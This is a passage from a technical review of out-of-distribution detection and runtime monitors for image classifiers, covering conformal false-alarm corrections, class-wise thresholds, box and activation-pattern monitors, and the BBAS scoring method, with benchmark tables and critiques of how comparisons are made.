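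Novello and colleagues use these simultaneous margins to correct benchmark results, treating the in-distribution test images as the calibration set. At any threshold, the benchmark's false-alarm rate f is the share of these images that score above it, and the true rate may be higher. They replace f with a corrected rate h(f), where h is an increasing function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate is no higher than the corrected one at any threshold. For large samples, one version from Bates and colleagues is

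h(f) = f + c × √(f(1 − f)/n)

where c is about 4.2 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01. Novello and colleagues use a version that adjusts the margin by simulation, so that the guarantee also holds for small samples.

The same function h corrects two other metrics. FPR@TPR95, as the paper uses the term, is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that flags 95% of OOD inputs, and the conformal version applies h to that rate. Other papers use the name with the classes swapped. Conformal AUROC is the area under the ROC curve after replacing each false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis with its corrected value.

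With δ = 0.01, they recalculated results for 18 detectors from OpenOOD, a collection of benchmarks for image classifiers. "Near" OOD images resemble the training images more than "far" ones do.

| In-distribution images | OOD type | Best detector | AUROC | Conformal AUROC | Lead over runner-up, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | KNN | 90.70% | 89.69% | 2.19, 2.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | VIM | 93.14% | 92.25% | 0.04, 0.06 |
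| CIFAR-100 | near | MLS | 81.04% | 79.58% | 0.06, 0.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | KNN | 82.32% | 80.93% | 0.21, 0.24 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | TempScale | 83.66% | 82.21% | 0.36, 0.36 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | ASH | 94.23% | 93.11% | 0.76, 0.86 |

AUROC fell by 0.8 to 2.0 points across all detectors and settings. The best detector stayed the same in all six settings. Only three pairs of detectors swapped ranks, and the detectors in each pair were initially no more than 0.21 points apart. FPR@TPR95 mostly rose by 2 to 3 points. For KNN, which scores an image by its distance from the training images, it rose from 34.5% to 36.7% on near OOD images with CIFAR-10. The best detectors by this metric also stayed the same.

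The rankings barely change because the correction applies the same increasing function to every detector. On a single pair of datasets, it therefore cannot change rankings by FPR@TPR95. Rankings by AUROC can change when two ROC curves cross, because the correction stretches the part of each curve where the false-alarm rate is low.

Novello and colleagues point out that a new detector's reported lead is often a fraction of a point, which is smaller than the correction. This is a good reason to distrust such leads, but the correction does not test whether one detector is better than another. It gives a cautious figure for each detector separately, whereas the uncertainty in the difference depends on how the two detectors' errors correlate, as in Miller's formula for paired results. The correction also leaves out the sampling error in the detection rate due to the limited number of OOD images.

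A fall of one or two points in AUROC also understates the uncertainty at low false-alarm rates. By the large-sample formula, with 10,000 images, the correction raises a false-alarm rate of 50% to 52.1%, a relative increase of 4%, but it raises a rate of 1% to 1.4%, an increase of 42%. A safety assessor who cares about a 1% false-alarm rate would learn more from the corrected rate at that threshold than from conformal AUROC.

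Corrections were larger on ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets, many with small test sets. On its glass dataset, the AUROC of the isolation forest detector fell from 0.77 to 0.65, with δ = 0.05. On the fraud dataset, the top-ranked detector changed, as COF's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.82 and HBOS's only from 0.90 to 0.86. One correction function is unlikely to produce such different drops on the same inputs, so the two detectors were probably scored on samples of different sizes.

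### Different classes, different false-alarm rates

Guarrera and colleagues, who showed in simulations that the overall false-alarm rate changes with the class mix, also measured the rate for each predicted class. With a single threshold on the classifier's highest output, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.5% to 8.8% across the ten classes of CIFAR-10, from 0% to 24% across the 43 classes of a traffic-sign dataset, and from 0% to 27% across the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. On the traffic signs, a different detector, a one-class support vector machine, rejected 99% of the legitimate images in one class.

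Differences of this size make the overall false-alarm rate sensitive to the class mix. Suppose half of a camera's images belong to a class with a 2.5% false-alarm rate and half to a class with an 8.8% rate. The overall rate is 5.7%. If the second class grows to 90% of images, the overall rate rises to 8.2%.

As a remedy, Guarrera and colleagues set a separate threshold for each predicted class, using the calibration scores in that class. At 5% false alarms overall, the average detection rate of the highest-output detector changed from 61% to 58% with CIFAR-10, from 27% to 29% with CIFAR-100 and from 43% to 35% with ImageNet. They consider the loss slight compared with the gain in stability, but that judgment is easier to accept for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet.

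They report that class-wise thresholds hold the false-alarm rate almost constant, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points across the CIFAR-10 classes. With about 1,000 test images per class, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so they probably measured these rates on the same images they used to set the thresholds. The rates would vary more on new images. They would also change somewhat with the class mix, because the images a classifier assigns to a class include misclassified images from other classes.

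Each class needs its own calibration set, so the sample sizes above apply to each class separately. A conformal threshold at 1% needs at least 99 calibration images in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Keeping the standard deviation of the false-alarm rate to a tenth of that target takes about 10 million images in total. The study's 50,000 ImageNet images provide 50 per class, which is enough for a coarse threshold at 5% but too few to set one at 1%.

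A false-alarm rate that is correct within each class can still mislead the person who reads the alarms. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), a study of astronomical spectra, sets conformal thresholds for each predicted class with a target of 5%. Among the fifth of in-distribution spectra with the highest scores, the false-alarm rate is about 25%, because all the false alarms fall in that fifth and 5% is a quarter of 20%. For an astronomer who already knows that a spectrum has a high score, the 5% rate understates the chance of a false alarm.

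### Combined scores, contaminated data and drift

Several recent methods combine detectors, which makes the overall false-alarm rate harder to control. The method in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) accepts an input only if it passes three detectors, each with its own conformal threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The paper notes that this gives no joint guarantee. The combined rate would be 14.3% if the detectors' false alarms were independent, and 15% in the worst case.

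Calibrating the combined score corrects its false-alarm rate. Bomatter and colleagues map each image to values that should look like random noise, then test whether those values have the wrong distribution and whether they are correlated. They use half of the calibration set to convert both test results to quantiles, take the larger quantile as the combined score, and use the other half to set its threshold. On CIFAR-10 test images, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the target over the whole range, but it did not when the maximum was left uncalibrated. The detector's AUROC was 0.946 against house-number photographs, compared with 0.802 for the best of three competing methods, but only 0.671 against photographs of faces.

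Their theorem gives a much weaker assurance than the experiment. With 5,000 calibration images and 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 14.6 percentage points above the target. The Beta distribution gives a tighter answer. The first half of the images fixes the combined score, so the other 2,500 serve as an ordinary calibration set. At a 1% target, the false-alarm rate then has a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

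*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that OOD inputs in the calibration set often push a detector's false-alarm rate well below its target and make it miss more OOD inputs. If 10 of 1,000 calibration inputs are OOD and have the ten highest scores, the 1% threshold is the lowest of those ten scores, which is above the score of every in-distribution calibration input. The detector then raises almost no false alarms and misses every OOD input that scores below the threshold. If the OOD inputs in the calibration set have unusually low scores, they can instead raise the false-alarm rate.

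Drift can also break the guarantee. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which sets thresholds for phishing filters, bounds the resulting false-alarm rate by α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of legitimate email. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. A distance of only 0.01 could therefore double a 1% false-alarm rate.

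Where the mix of inputs has changed but the meaning of "normal" has not, the software by Hennhöfer and colleagues can give more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new data. This requires calibration inputs of every kind that now arrives, because no weighting can stand in for a kind that is missing. The software can also watch for drift by keeping a running product, starting at 1 and multiplied after each input by

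ε × p^(ε − 1)

where p is the input's conformal p-value and ε is now a setting between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. An alarm when the product reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off without a change in the data, however long the stream. The bound requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, which a single fixed calibration set does not strictly ensure.

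### Updating the threshold with human feedback

People who investigate alarms learn which inputs were OOD, and a system can use their answers to adjust its threshold. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) does this to control missed detections. It treats in-distribution inputs as the positive class, so the "false positive rate" it keeps below 5% is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts. In effect, it keeps the detection rate above 95% and tries to reduce false alarms.

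A person labels every input that the system flags, along with a random 20% of those it accepts. Each OOD input found among the accepted ones counts five times because only a fifth of them are labeled. The system uses these counts to estimate the miss rate at every possible threshold and adds a margin for sampling error. It then chooses the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while keeping the estimate plus the margin below 5%. It also periodically retrains the scoring rule on the OOD inputs found so far.

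Yamada and colleagues tested the system with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and OOD images making up 20% of the stream. They cite OpenOOD results in which detectors with a threshold fixed at a 5% false-alarm rate missed between 32% and 91% of OOD inputs. With feedback, the miss rate stayed below 5% while the OOD source stayed the same. The system begins by flagging everything, a 100% false-alarm rate, because it has too few OOD examples to justify any other threshold. Later, retraining the score raised the share of accepted in-distribution images by over 40% compared with moving the threshold alone, when both versions started from the same score, based on the classifier's outputs.

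After 50,000 inputs, the researchers changed the OOD source. When the new OOD images were harder to distinguish from CIFAR-10, misses temporarily rose above 5%, and the version with retraining at first missed more than the version with a fixed score, because its score had been fitted to the old OOD images. The proof that misses stay below the limit applies only when the OOD source doesn't change, and only to a more cautious version of the algorithm. The tested version uses a smaller, tuned margin.

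## Activation-pattern and box monitors: comparisons with one point each

The detectors in the ATLAS and OpenOOD comparisons output scores, so researchers can set them all to the same false-alarm rate. A yes/no monitor usually comes with a single operating point. The activation-pattern monitor and the box monitor are both yes/no monitors from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Each records how a trained classifier's neurons respond to the training images and rejects a new input whose response falls outside that record.

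### Recording which neurons fire

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, designed their monitor for layers that replace negative values with zero. A neuron in such a layer is on if its output is positive and off otherwise, so a layer of 40 neurons turns each image into a string of 40 bits. To build the monitor:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and keep those that it classifies correctly.
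2. For each class, store every bit pattern that these images produce in the chosen layer.
3. Choose a tolerance γ and add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ bits.

For each new image, the network predicts a class, and the monitor raises a warning if the image's pattern is not in the set for that class.

With three neurons and the stored pattern 001, a tolerance of γ = 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. The set of accepted patterns grows quickly with γ. With 21 neurons and a single stored pattern, the monitor accepts 22 patterns at γ = 1 and 1,562 at γ = 3, out of about two million possible patterns. Raising γ can only remove warnings, so it lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. γ therefore acts as a threshold with a few whole-number settings.

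Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. In the traffic-sign test, they built it only for the stop sign and monitored a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages, which are consistent with totals of 10,000 digit images but only 240 traffic-sign images, presumably those that concern the stop sign.

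| Images | Tolerance γ | Share flagged | Misclassified images flagged | Correctly classified images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 82 | 684 |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 44 | 157 |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 19 | 41 |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 8 | 71 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.0% | 7 | 29 |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 7 | 10 |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 6 | 5 |

With a tolerance (γ) of 0, the traffic-sign monitor flagged 32.92% of the validation images, although the network misclassified only about 3.27% of images across all signs. Cheng and colleagues concluded that this setting was too strict. Raising the tolerance to 3 removed 66 of the 71 warnings on correctly classified images and only two of the eight on misclassified ones. The tradeoff was worse for the digits, where the monitor flagged 82 of the 119 misclassified images at γ = 0 but only 19 at γ = 2.

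All of these images came from the same source as the training data, so the share flagged is the monitor's false-alarm rate in the sense used for OOD detectors. The experiment has no corresponding detection rate. Cheng and colleagues measured whether warnings coincide with classification errors, not whether the monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs.

### Recording the range of each neuron

The box monitor by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, uses the neurons' actual values. To build it:

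1. For each class, collect the layer's outputs for the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Divide these outputs into clusters of nearby points, adding clusters until one more would improve the fit by less than a chosen fraction τ.
3. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These ranges form a box.

The monitor accepts a new input if the layer's outputs for that input lie inside at least one box of the predicted class. If the monitor checks several layers, the outputs of every layer must meet this condition.

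The paper illustrates this with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons in the watched layer. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2020), in the slides for *Outside the Box*, give the weights:

n₁ = max(0, −0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂)

n₂ = max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂)

The four training inputs of the first class produce the (n₁, n₂) pairs (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). With one cluster, the box for this class runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for n₁ and from 0.45 to 0.51 for n₂. The box for the second class, which has five training inputs, runs from 0 to 0.04 for n₁ and from 0.27 to 0.39 for n₂.

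The network predicts the first class for two new inputs. The input (0.3, 0.7) produces the pair (0.50, 0.51). Both values are within that class's ranges, though n₂ is barely inside, so the monitor accepts the input. The input (0.2, 0.3) produces (0.20, 0.24). Both values are too low, so the monitor rejects it.

An activation-pattern monitor would accept both inputs. Each training input of the first class turns both neurons on, and (0.2, 0.3) does too, but more weakly. The difference between the monitors is smaller in a real layer, where dozens of neurons produce many distinct patterns.

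A box also covers corners that contain no training points, so it misses OOD inputs that land there. Using more and smaller clusters removes some of this empty space. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, tried 12 values of τ on handwritten digits, with photographs of clothing as the OOD inputs. At most settings the monitors raised few false alarms but missed many clothing images. Lowering τ caught more of these images, but Wu et al. warn that very small clusters overfit, and a cluster may contain only one training image. Changing τ therefore moves the operating point, even though the finished monitor only accepts or rejects.

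### Boxes against softmax thresholds

Henzinger and colleagues created OOD inputs by training each network on some of the classes in a dataset and testing it on all of them. They used digits, clothing, traffic signs and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and varied the number of known classes from two upwards.

They compared the box monitor with a detector that rejects an image if the softmax value for the predicted class is below a threshold. Softmax turns a classifier's outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. They used thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, rescaled for the number of classes, so 0.9 became 0.95 with two classes.

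The comparison on digits and clothing also included the activation-pattern monitor, which used the 40 neurons of the last hidden layer. On the larger network used for the other datasets, building this monitor for a layer of 84 neurons ran out of memory. On the digits, the box monitor used 283 neurons across four layers, so it had more information than the activation-pattern monitor.

The results are bar charts with one bar for each combination of detector and number of known classes. Each bar divides the test images into correct warnings, misses and false warnings, and the remainder are images the detector correctly accepted. The softmax thresholds performed poorly when the network knew few classes, even after the rescaling. Henzinger and colleagues attribute this to confident outputs on unfamiliar images. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng,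 Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) reports the same problem in a digit classifier given 10,000 clothing images. About 4,000 of them received a softmax value above 0.95, so a threshold of 0.95 would miss about 40% of them.

The bars show each detector at the setting its users chose, but the false-alarm rates differ, so the bars don't establish which detector is better. The thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 were round numbers, not chosen to match the box monitor's false-alarm rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a box monitor detects 70% of OOD images with 5% false alarms, while a softmax detector detects 55% with 2% false alarms at one threshold and 75% with 8% at another. At 5% false alarms, the softmax detector would detect between 55% and 75%, so it could do better or worse than the box monitor.

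Bar heights can also mislead because they are shares of all test images. With two of ten equally common classes known, 20% of the test images are in-distribution, so a 10% false-alarm rate takes up two percentage points of the bar. With nine known classes, the same rate takes up nine points. To get the false-alarm rate, a reader has to divide these points by the percentage of test images that are in-distribution.

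Wu and colleagues point out that the correct warnings also include warnings about known images that the network misclassified. An OOD comparison would count these as false alarms. The difference matters most on CIFAR-10, where test accuracy fell as low as 71% for some numbers of classes. If the network with nine known classes had that accuracy, the known images it misclassified made up about 26% of all test images, compared with only 10% for the unknown class. Most of the correct warnings could then be about known images.

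One point each is enough to rank two detectors when one has both the higher detection rate and the lower false-alarm rate. Henzinger and colleagues report such a result on the digits, where boxes in four layers beat octagons (boxes with extra diagonal limits) in one layer on both rates. This shows which monitor is better at those settings, but not that boxes are the better shape, because the number of layers also differed.

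### Zero false alarms on the training images

A box monitor never rejects an image used to build it. Its boxes contain the outputs of all those images, so its false-alarm rate on them is zero by construction. The activation-pattern monitor has the same property. (Neither stores training images that the network misclassifies, so either monitor may reject some of those.)

As with thresholds set on training scores, this zero is not evidence about new images. Cheng and colleagues (2018) value the certainty that every warning means a pattern outside the stored set. That was true of every warning in their traffic-sign experiment, including the 71 on images the network had classified correctly.

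The reasoning behind conformal thresholds gives an idea of how many false alarms to expect. Suppose that a class has n training images and one box, and that a new image of the class is exchangeable with them. For any one neuron, the new value falls outside the recorded range only if it is the lowest or the highest of the n + 1 values, which has a probability of at most 2/(n + 1). With d watched neurons, the probabilities add up to at most

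false-alarm rate ≤ 2d / (n + 1)

With 283 neurons and about 6,000 training images per digit, the bound on the false-alarm rate is 9.4%. The actual rate could be lower, because neurons in a layer often leave their ranges together and many have a minimum of zero, which no image can go below. It could also be higher, because splitting a box into clusters leaves gaps and a network tends to respond more regularly to its training images than to new ones.

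The bound is also higher for classes with few training images. With 84 neurons and 500 training images, it rises to 34%. Henzinger and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 training images per traffic sign and judged this too few for the boxes to stabilize. They used coarser clusters for that dataset and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

They also tested a version of the monitor whose boxes include the test images of the known classes. This version gives no false warnings, and its detection of unfamiliar images often barely changes. They say they did this to simulate a converged monitor, meaning one whose boxes would not grow if more images of the known classes were added. They prove that when such a monitor rejects an image, the image never belongs to the class the network predicted.

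The result is encouraging as a simulation, because it suggests that the boxes can grow to cover more ordinary images without taking in many unfamiliar ones. But the false-alarm rate is again zero by construction, because it was measured on the same images that were used to enlarge the boxes. Adding 1,000 test images to the 6,000 training images of each digit lowers the bound above from 9.4% to 8.1%. On new digits, the enlarged monitor would probably still raise some false alarms, though somewhat fewer than the original.

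Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tested activation-pattern monitors on a laboratory race track and found that small changes in lighting caused false alarms on new images. Cheng considers a false-alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving. For a camera that takes ten images a second, that rate means 360 false alarms an hour.

Cheng's remedy is to store, for each training image, the full range of values each neuron could take if the input, or the output of an earlier layer, changed by up to a set amount. The false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, which is 45 false alarms an hour at ten images a second. Detection of unfamiliar scenes, such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, stayed roughly the same. If detection did not get worse, the new monitor is better than the old one, and we can conclude this without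 matching their false-alarm rates. Some other monitors in the trial had no false alarms, but they also raised few warnings of any kind.

### A floor of 70% accuracy

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a software tool that tunes and compares monitors. Its main table ranks 19 monitors by AUROC for a classifier of handwritten digits, but it leaves out the box monitor. A box has a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, so it has no single threshold to vary and therefore no ROC curve. Researchers can get a curve by enlarging the boxes step by step or by scoring an input's distance from them, as in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026).

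Azeem and colleagues ran another comparison to include the box monitor, alongside three score-based detectors. Energy calculates its score from the classifier's raw outputs. ODIN uses a softened version of softmax and slightly alters each image before scoring it. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues introduced the third, the Gaussian monitor, in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*. It gives each neuron a range around its average value and flags an image if too many neurons are outside their ranges.

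The software tried random settings for each monitor and kept the setting that detected the most CIFAR-10 photographs while still accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. Azeem and colleagues then tested the tuned monitors on several kinds of OOD input, including digits with added random noise.

| Monitor | Digits accepted | False-alarm rate | CIFAR-10 photographs detected | Noisy digits detected |
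|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 71.13% | 28.87% | 99% | 28.63% |
| ODIN | 83.10% | 16.90% | 2% | 19.13% |
| Box | 90.95% | 9.05% | 0% | 9.31% |
| Energy | 96.73% | 3.27% | 17% | 7.8% |

The Gaussian monitor detected by far the most photographs, but it ended close to the 70% floor, with nearly nine times as many false alarms as Energy. Azeem and colleagues note this trade-off and conclude that each monitor needs proper tuning.

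A minimum accuracy only caps a monitor's false-alarm rate. The comparison would be matched if every monitor reached the 30% cap. A perfect search would push a score-based detector towards the cap, because lowering the threshold can only increase detection. A random search tries a limited number of settings and may miss those near the cap. If a monitor detects no photographs at any setting, settings with more false alarms would also rank no higher in the search, which may have happened with the box monitor.

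One point each is still enough to rank Energy above ODIN and the box monitor on the photographs, because Energy detected more of them and raised fewer false alarms. The other two detectors rejected ordinary digits more often than photographs, so at these settings they were worse than random flagging.

The size of the Gaussian monitor's lead over Energy is uncertain. Flagging extra inputs at random, as with the within-run scan for ATLAS, would raise Energy's false-alarm rate to the Gaussian monitor's and bring its detection rate to 39% of the photographs. A lower threshold would probably detect more, but the published figures don't show how many.

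On the noisy digits, ranking by detection rate puts the wrong detector first. The Gaussian monitor again has the highest rate, 28.63%, but it flags ordinary digits just as often, so its alarms don't distinguish noisy digits from ordinary ones. Energy flags 7.8% of noisy digits and 3.27% of ordinary ones. If Energy also flagged digits at random until its false-alarm rate matched the Gaussian monitor's, it would detect 32% of noisy digits, more than the Gaussian monitor does. Energy also scores higher in the AUROC table for this kind of noise, with 65% against the Gaussian monitor's 48%.

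The same table is harder to reconcile with the result on photographs. It gives the Gaussian monitor an AUROC of 6% on CIFAR-10, which would mean that the monitor almost always rates ordinary digits as more unusual than photographs. But any ROC curve through the tuned monitor's operating point has an area of at least 70%. The table uses default settings, which may explain part of the gap, but the most likely explanation is that the software interpreted the scores in the wrong direction. Reversing them would give an AUROC of 94%.

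Azeem and colleagues also tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters, with the same 70% floor. This time the Gaussian monitor accepted more ordinary digits than Energy and detected more Japanese characters and clothing images, so it was better on those inputs. Energy detected more noisy, blurred and rotated digits but raised more false alarms, so we can't tell which monitor is better on those.

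## Giving a box monitor a score, and what to do when there is none

Several comparisons of yes/no monitors have no clear winner, because one monitor detected more OOD inputs but also raised more false alarms. If the box monitor had a score, researchers could set it to the same false-alarm rate as any other detector. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (March 2026) provides such a score. Its detector, BBAS, keeps the boxes but measures how badly an input violates them.

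### Counting and measuring violations

Let φᵢ(x) be the i-th monitored value for input x, and let a box c allow values from Lᵢ to Uᵢ. The exceedance count for class k is the number of values outside their ranges, for whichever box of that class gives the smallest number:

EC(x, k) = min over boxes c of class k: Σᵢ 1[φᵢ(x) < Lᵢ or φᵢ(x) > Uᵢ]

The exceedance distance adds up the sizes of the violations instead:

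ED(x, k) = min over boxes c of class k: Σᵢ max(0, Lᵢ − φᵢ(x), φᵢ(x) − Uᵢ)

In the single-class version, k is the class the network predicts. The class-weighted version calculates the count or distance for every class and averages them, using the classifier's probabilities pₖ(x) as weights:

weighted score = Σₖ pₖ(x) × S(x, k), where S is EC or ED

For example, in the two-neuron network from the original box monitor, the rejected input was below the first class's box on both neurons, by 0.10 and 0.21, so its count is 2 and its distance is 0.31. The accepted input has a count and distance of zero, but it is outside the second class's box on both neurons, by a total of 0.58. If the classifier gave the second class a probability of 10%, the accepted input's class-weighted distance would be 0.058.

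BBAS also monitors convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at many positions in an image. For each filter, it records the lowest and highest output and the share of positions where the output is positive. It also records the values of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. A class with n training images gets about √n boxes, so a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 images gets 70 boxes of about 70 images each.

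### Results on OpenOOD

A score makes it possible to evaluate the box monitor on the OpenOOD benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC in percent, first for far and then for near OOD images. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the nearest class average, allowing for how the features vary together. RMDS is a stronger variant. KNN uses the distance to the nearest training images. VIM combines the classifier's outputs with unusual directions in its features, and SCALE rescales the network's internal values before calculating a score.

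| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 89.72 / 84.20 | 69.39 / 58.69 | 74.72 / 61.93 | 74.25 / 55.44 |
| RMDS | 92.20 / 89.80 | 82.92 / 80.15 | 88.06 / 82.57 | 86.38 / 76.99 |
| KNN | 92.96 / 90.64 | 82.40 / 80.18 | 93.16 / 81.57 | 90.18 / 71.10 |
| VIM | 93.48 / 88.68 | 81.70 / 74.98 | 91.26 / 78.68 | 92.68 / 72.08 |
| SCALE | 86.39 / 84.84 | 81.42 / 80.99 | 93.98 / 84.84 | 96.53 / 81.36 |
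| BBAS, count | 94.47 / 90.67 | 88.03 / 77.45 | 91.52 / 79.91 | 91.83 / 75.54 |
| BBAS, distance | 95.15 / 90.70 | 87.26 / 77.34 | 91.35 / 79.93 | 91.20 / 74.31 |
| BBAS, weighted count | 94.50 / 90.74 | 88.65 / 79.96 | 94.83 / 83.58 | 95.11 / 78.60 |
| BBAS, weighted distance | 95.08 / 90.76 | 87.55 / 80.26 | 95.07 / 84.09 | 95.13 / 77.90 |

On far OOD images, a version of BBAS has the highest AUROC on three of the four datasets, and SCALE has the highest on ImageNet-1K. On near OOD images, SCALE leads on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where BBAS is ahead of KNN by 0.12 points, well within the reported variation of 0.45 points. Class weighting makes little difference on CIFAR-10 but adds up to four points on the ImageNet datasets, where the classifier is more often unsure which class an image belongs to.

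Much of the lead on the CIFAR datasets comes from monitoring more layers. When BBAS monitors only the penultimate layer, its count has an AUROC of 92.52% on far images with CIFAR-10, slightly below KNN, which also uses a single layer. With CIFAR-100, its AUROC on far images is 83.48%, about one point above KNN, compared with nearly six points above when it monitors more layers. However, the extra layers lower the AUROC on near images with CIFAR-100 from 79.62% to 77.45%.

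The developers did not tune BBAS on OpenOOD's validation data. They compared design choices on the same OOD test sets used for the final results, but this probably gave BBAS only a small advantage, because the default settings were not always the best. They took the rivals' results from the original papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard, and SCALE's CIFAR figures look unreliable. For CIFAR-10, SCALE's listed AUROC is between 91.74% and 98.72% on three of the four far OOD datasets. The listed average of 86.39% would require about 60% on the fourth, so the average and the separate figures probably come from different networks.

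### Ties

In the single-class version, the count and the distance are both zero exactly when an input fits at least one box of the predicted class, so flagging every input that scores above zero restores the yes/no monitor. This does not work for the class-weighted scores. Softmax gives every class some probability, so a weighted score is zero only if the input fits a box of every class. A threshold of zero would therefore flag nearly everything, including the accepted input in the two-neuron example.

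All inputs inside a box of the predicted class have a count of zero, so no threshold can separate them. If 8% of in-distribution inputs are outside the boxes, a threshold of zero gives a false-alarm rate of 8%, and any lower threshold flags every input. No threshold on the count can therefore match another detector's false-alarm rate of 10%.

These ties probably affect BBAS very little in its OpenOOD configuration. The probability that a new value falls outside the range of 70 comparable training values is at most 2/71, or 2.8%. With 500 monitored values, even an ordinary image would have about 14 values outside their ranges in a typical box. Few images would score zero, and the yes/no version of these small boxes would reject almost every ordinary image. Ties at zero matter more for monitors with larger boxes and fewer neurons, whose yes/no versions have a tolerable false-alarm rate.

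The count also creates ties above zero, because it takes only whole numbers. Suppose that 1,000 calibration inputs have these counts:

| Exceedance count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 920 | 45 | 20 | 8 | 7 |

Flagging counts above 2 gives a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, and flagging counts above 3 gives 0.7%, so no threshold gives 1%. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* draws ROC curves by tallying all inputs with the same score before adding the next point, so a curve drawn this way has no point between these two rates.

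For a 1% target, the conformal rule takes the 991st smallest score, which is 3, and flags only the seven inputs above it. The guarantee still holds, but a detector with a continuous score set to 1% would have over 40% more false alarms. To compare the two fairly, researchers can set that detector to 0.7% as well. They could also use the exceedance distance to order inputs with the same count, which would break most ties between inputs outside the boxes but none between inputs inside them.

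### Enlarging the boxes

Before BBAS, Henzinger and colleagues described a way to adjust their monitor by enlarging every box by a factor γ. For an input outside a box, they draw a line from the center of the box to the input. If the line leaves the box at distance d from the center and the input is at distance (1 + γ)d, the box must grow by γ in every direction to contain the input. The smallest γ that puts the input inside a box of its predicted class can be used as a score.

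For a digit classifier with five known and five unknown digits, they report that γ = 0.09 is the smallest enlargement that removes every false warning. They read this value from results on the test images, so the false-alarm rate on those images is zero by construction. They also don't count warnings about misclassified known digits as false.

Using the test images probably introduces little error here. About 5,000 of them show known digits, so the chance that a new image of a known digit needs a larger γ than all of them is about 1 in 5,000. An operator who wants a particular false-alarm rate can set γ to a quantile of its values on a calibration set, as with any other score.

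Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, use a closely related score that avoids the ties at zero. For monitored values pᵢ, a cluster center cᵢ and half the width of the box rᵢ,

score = maxᵢ |pᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ

with the minimum taken over the clusters of the predicted class. If the cluster center is also the center of the box, an input on the border scores 1, and one that requires an enlargement of γ scores 1 + γ. Inputs inside the box score below 1, and the most central ones have the lowest scores. A threshold below 1 therefore shrinks the boxes and gives a higher false-alarm rate than the original monitor, which the exceedance count cannot do. In the two-neuron example, the accepted input scores 1, because its n₂ value is exactly on the border, and the rejected input scores 8.

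Lukina and colleagues tested this score in a system that sends each flagged image to a person to label and retrains the network when it has enough examples of a new class. They allowed every monitor the same number of labels, for example 3,000 for handwritten digits. With the new score, 81% of alarms on the digits were correct, compared with 60% for the original boxes and 71% for a softmax threshold of 0.9. On traffic signs, the new score came last with 67%, behind the original boxes with 70% and the softmax threshold with 75%.

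An equal budget caps the number of alarms but does not equalize the false-alarm rates. The new monitor also raised its threshold when too many of its warnings were false, while the other thresholds stayed fixed. A higher threshold usually makes alarms more reliable but increases misses, so the new monitor's advantage on digits may come partly from its threshold rather than its score.

### Matching a rival to a fixed monitor

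Sometimes nobody can add a score, for example because a supplier delivers the monitor as a sealed component. Researchers can still make a matched comparison by adjusting the rival:

1. Collect in-distribution inputs that neither detector used in training.
2. Run the monitor on them and record its false-alarm rate.
3. Set the rival's threshold so that it flags the same share of these inputs.
4. Compare the two detection rates on the same OOD inputs.

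Fresh inputs are essential in the first step, because a box monitor has no false alarms on the images used to build it.

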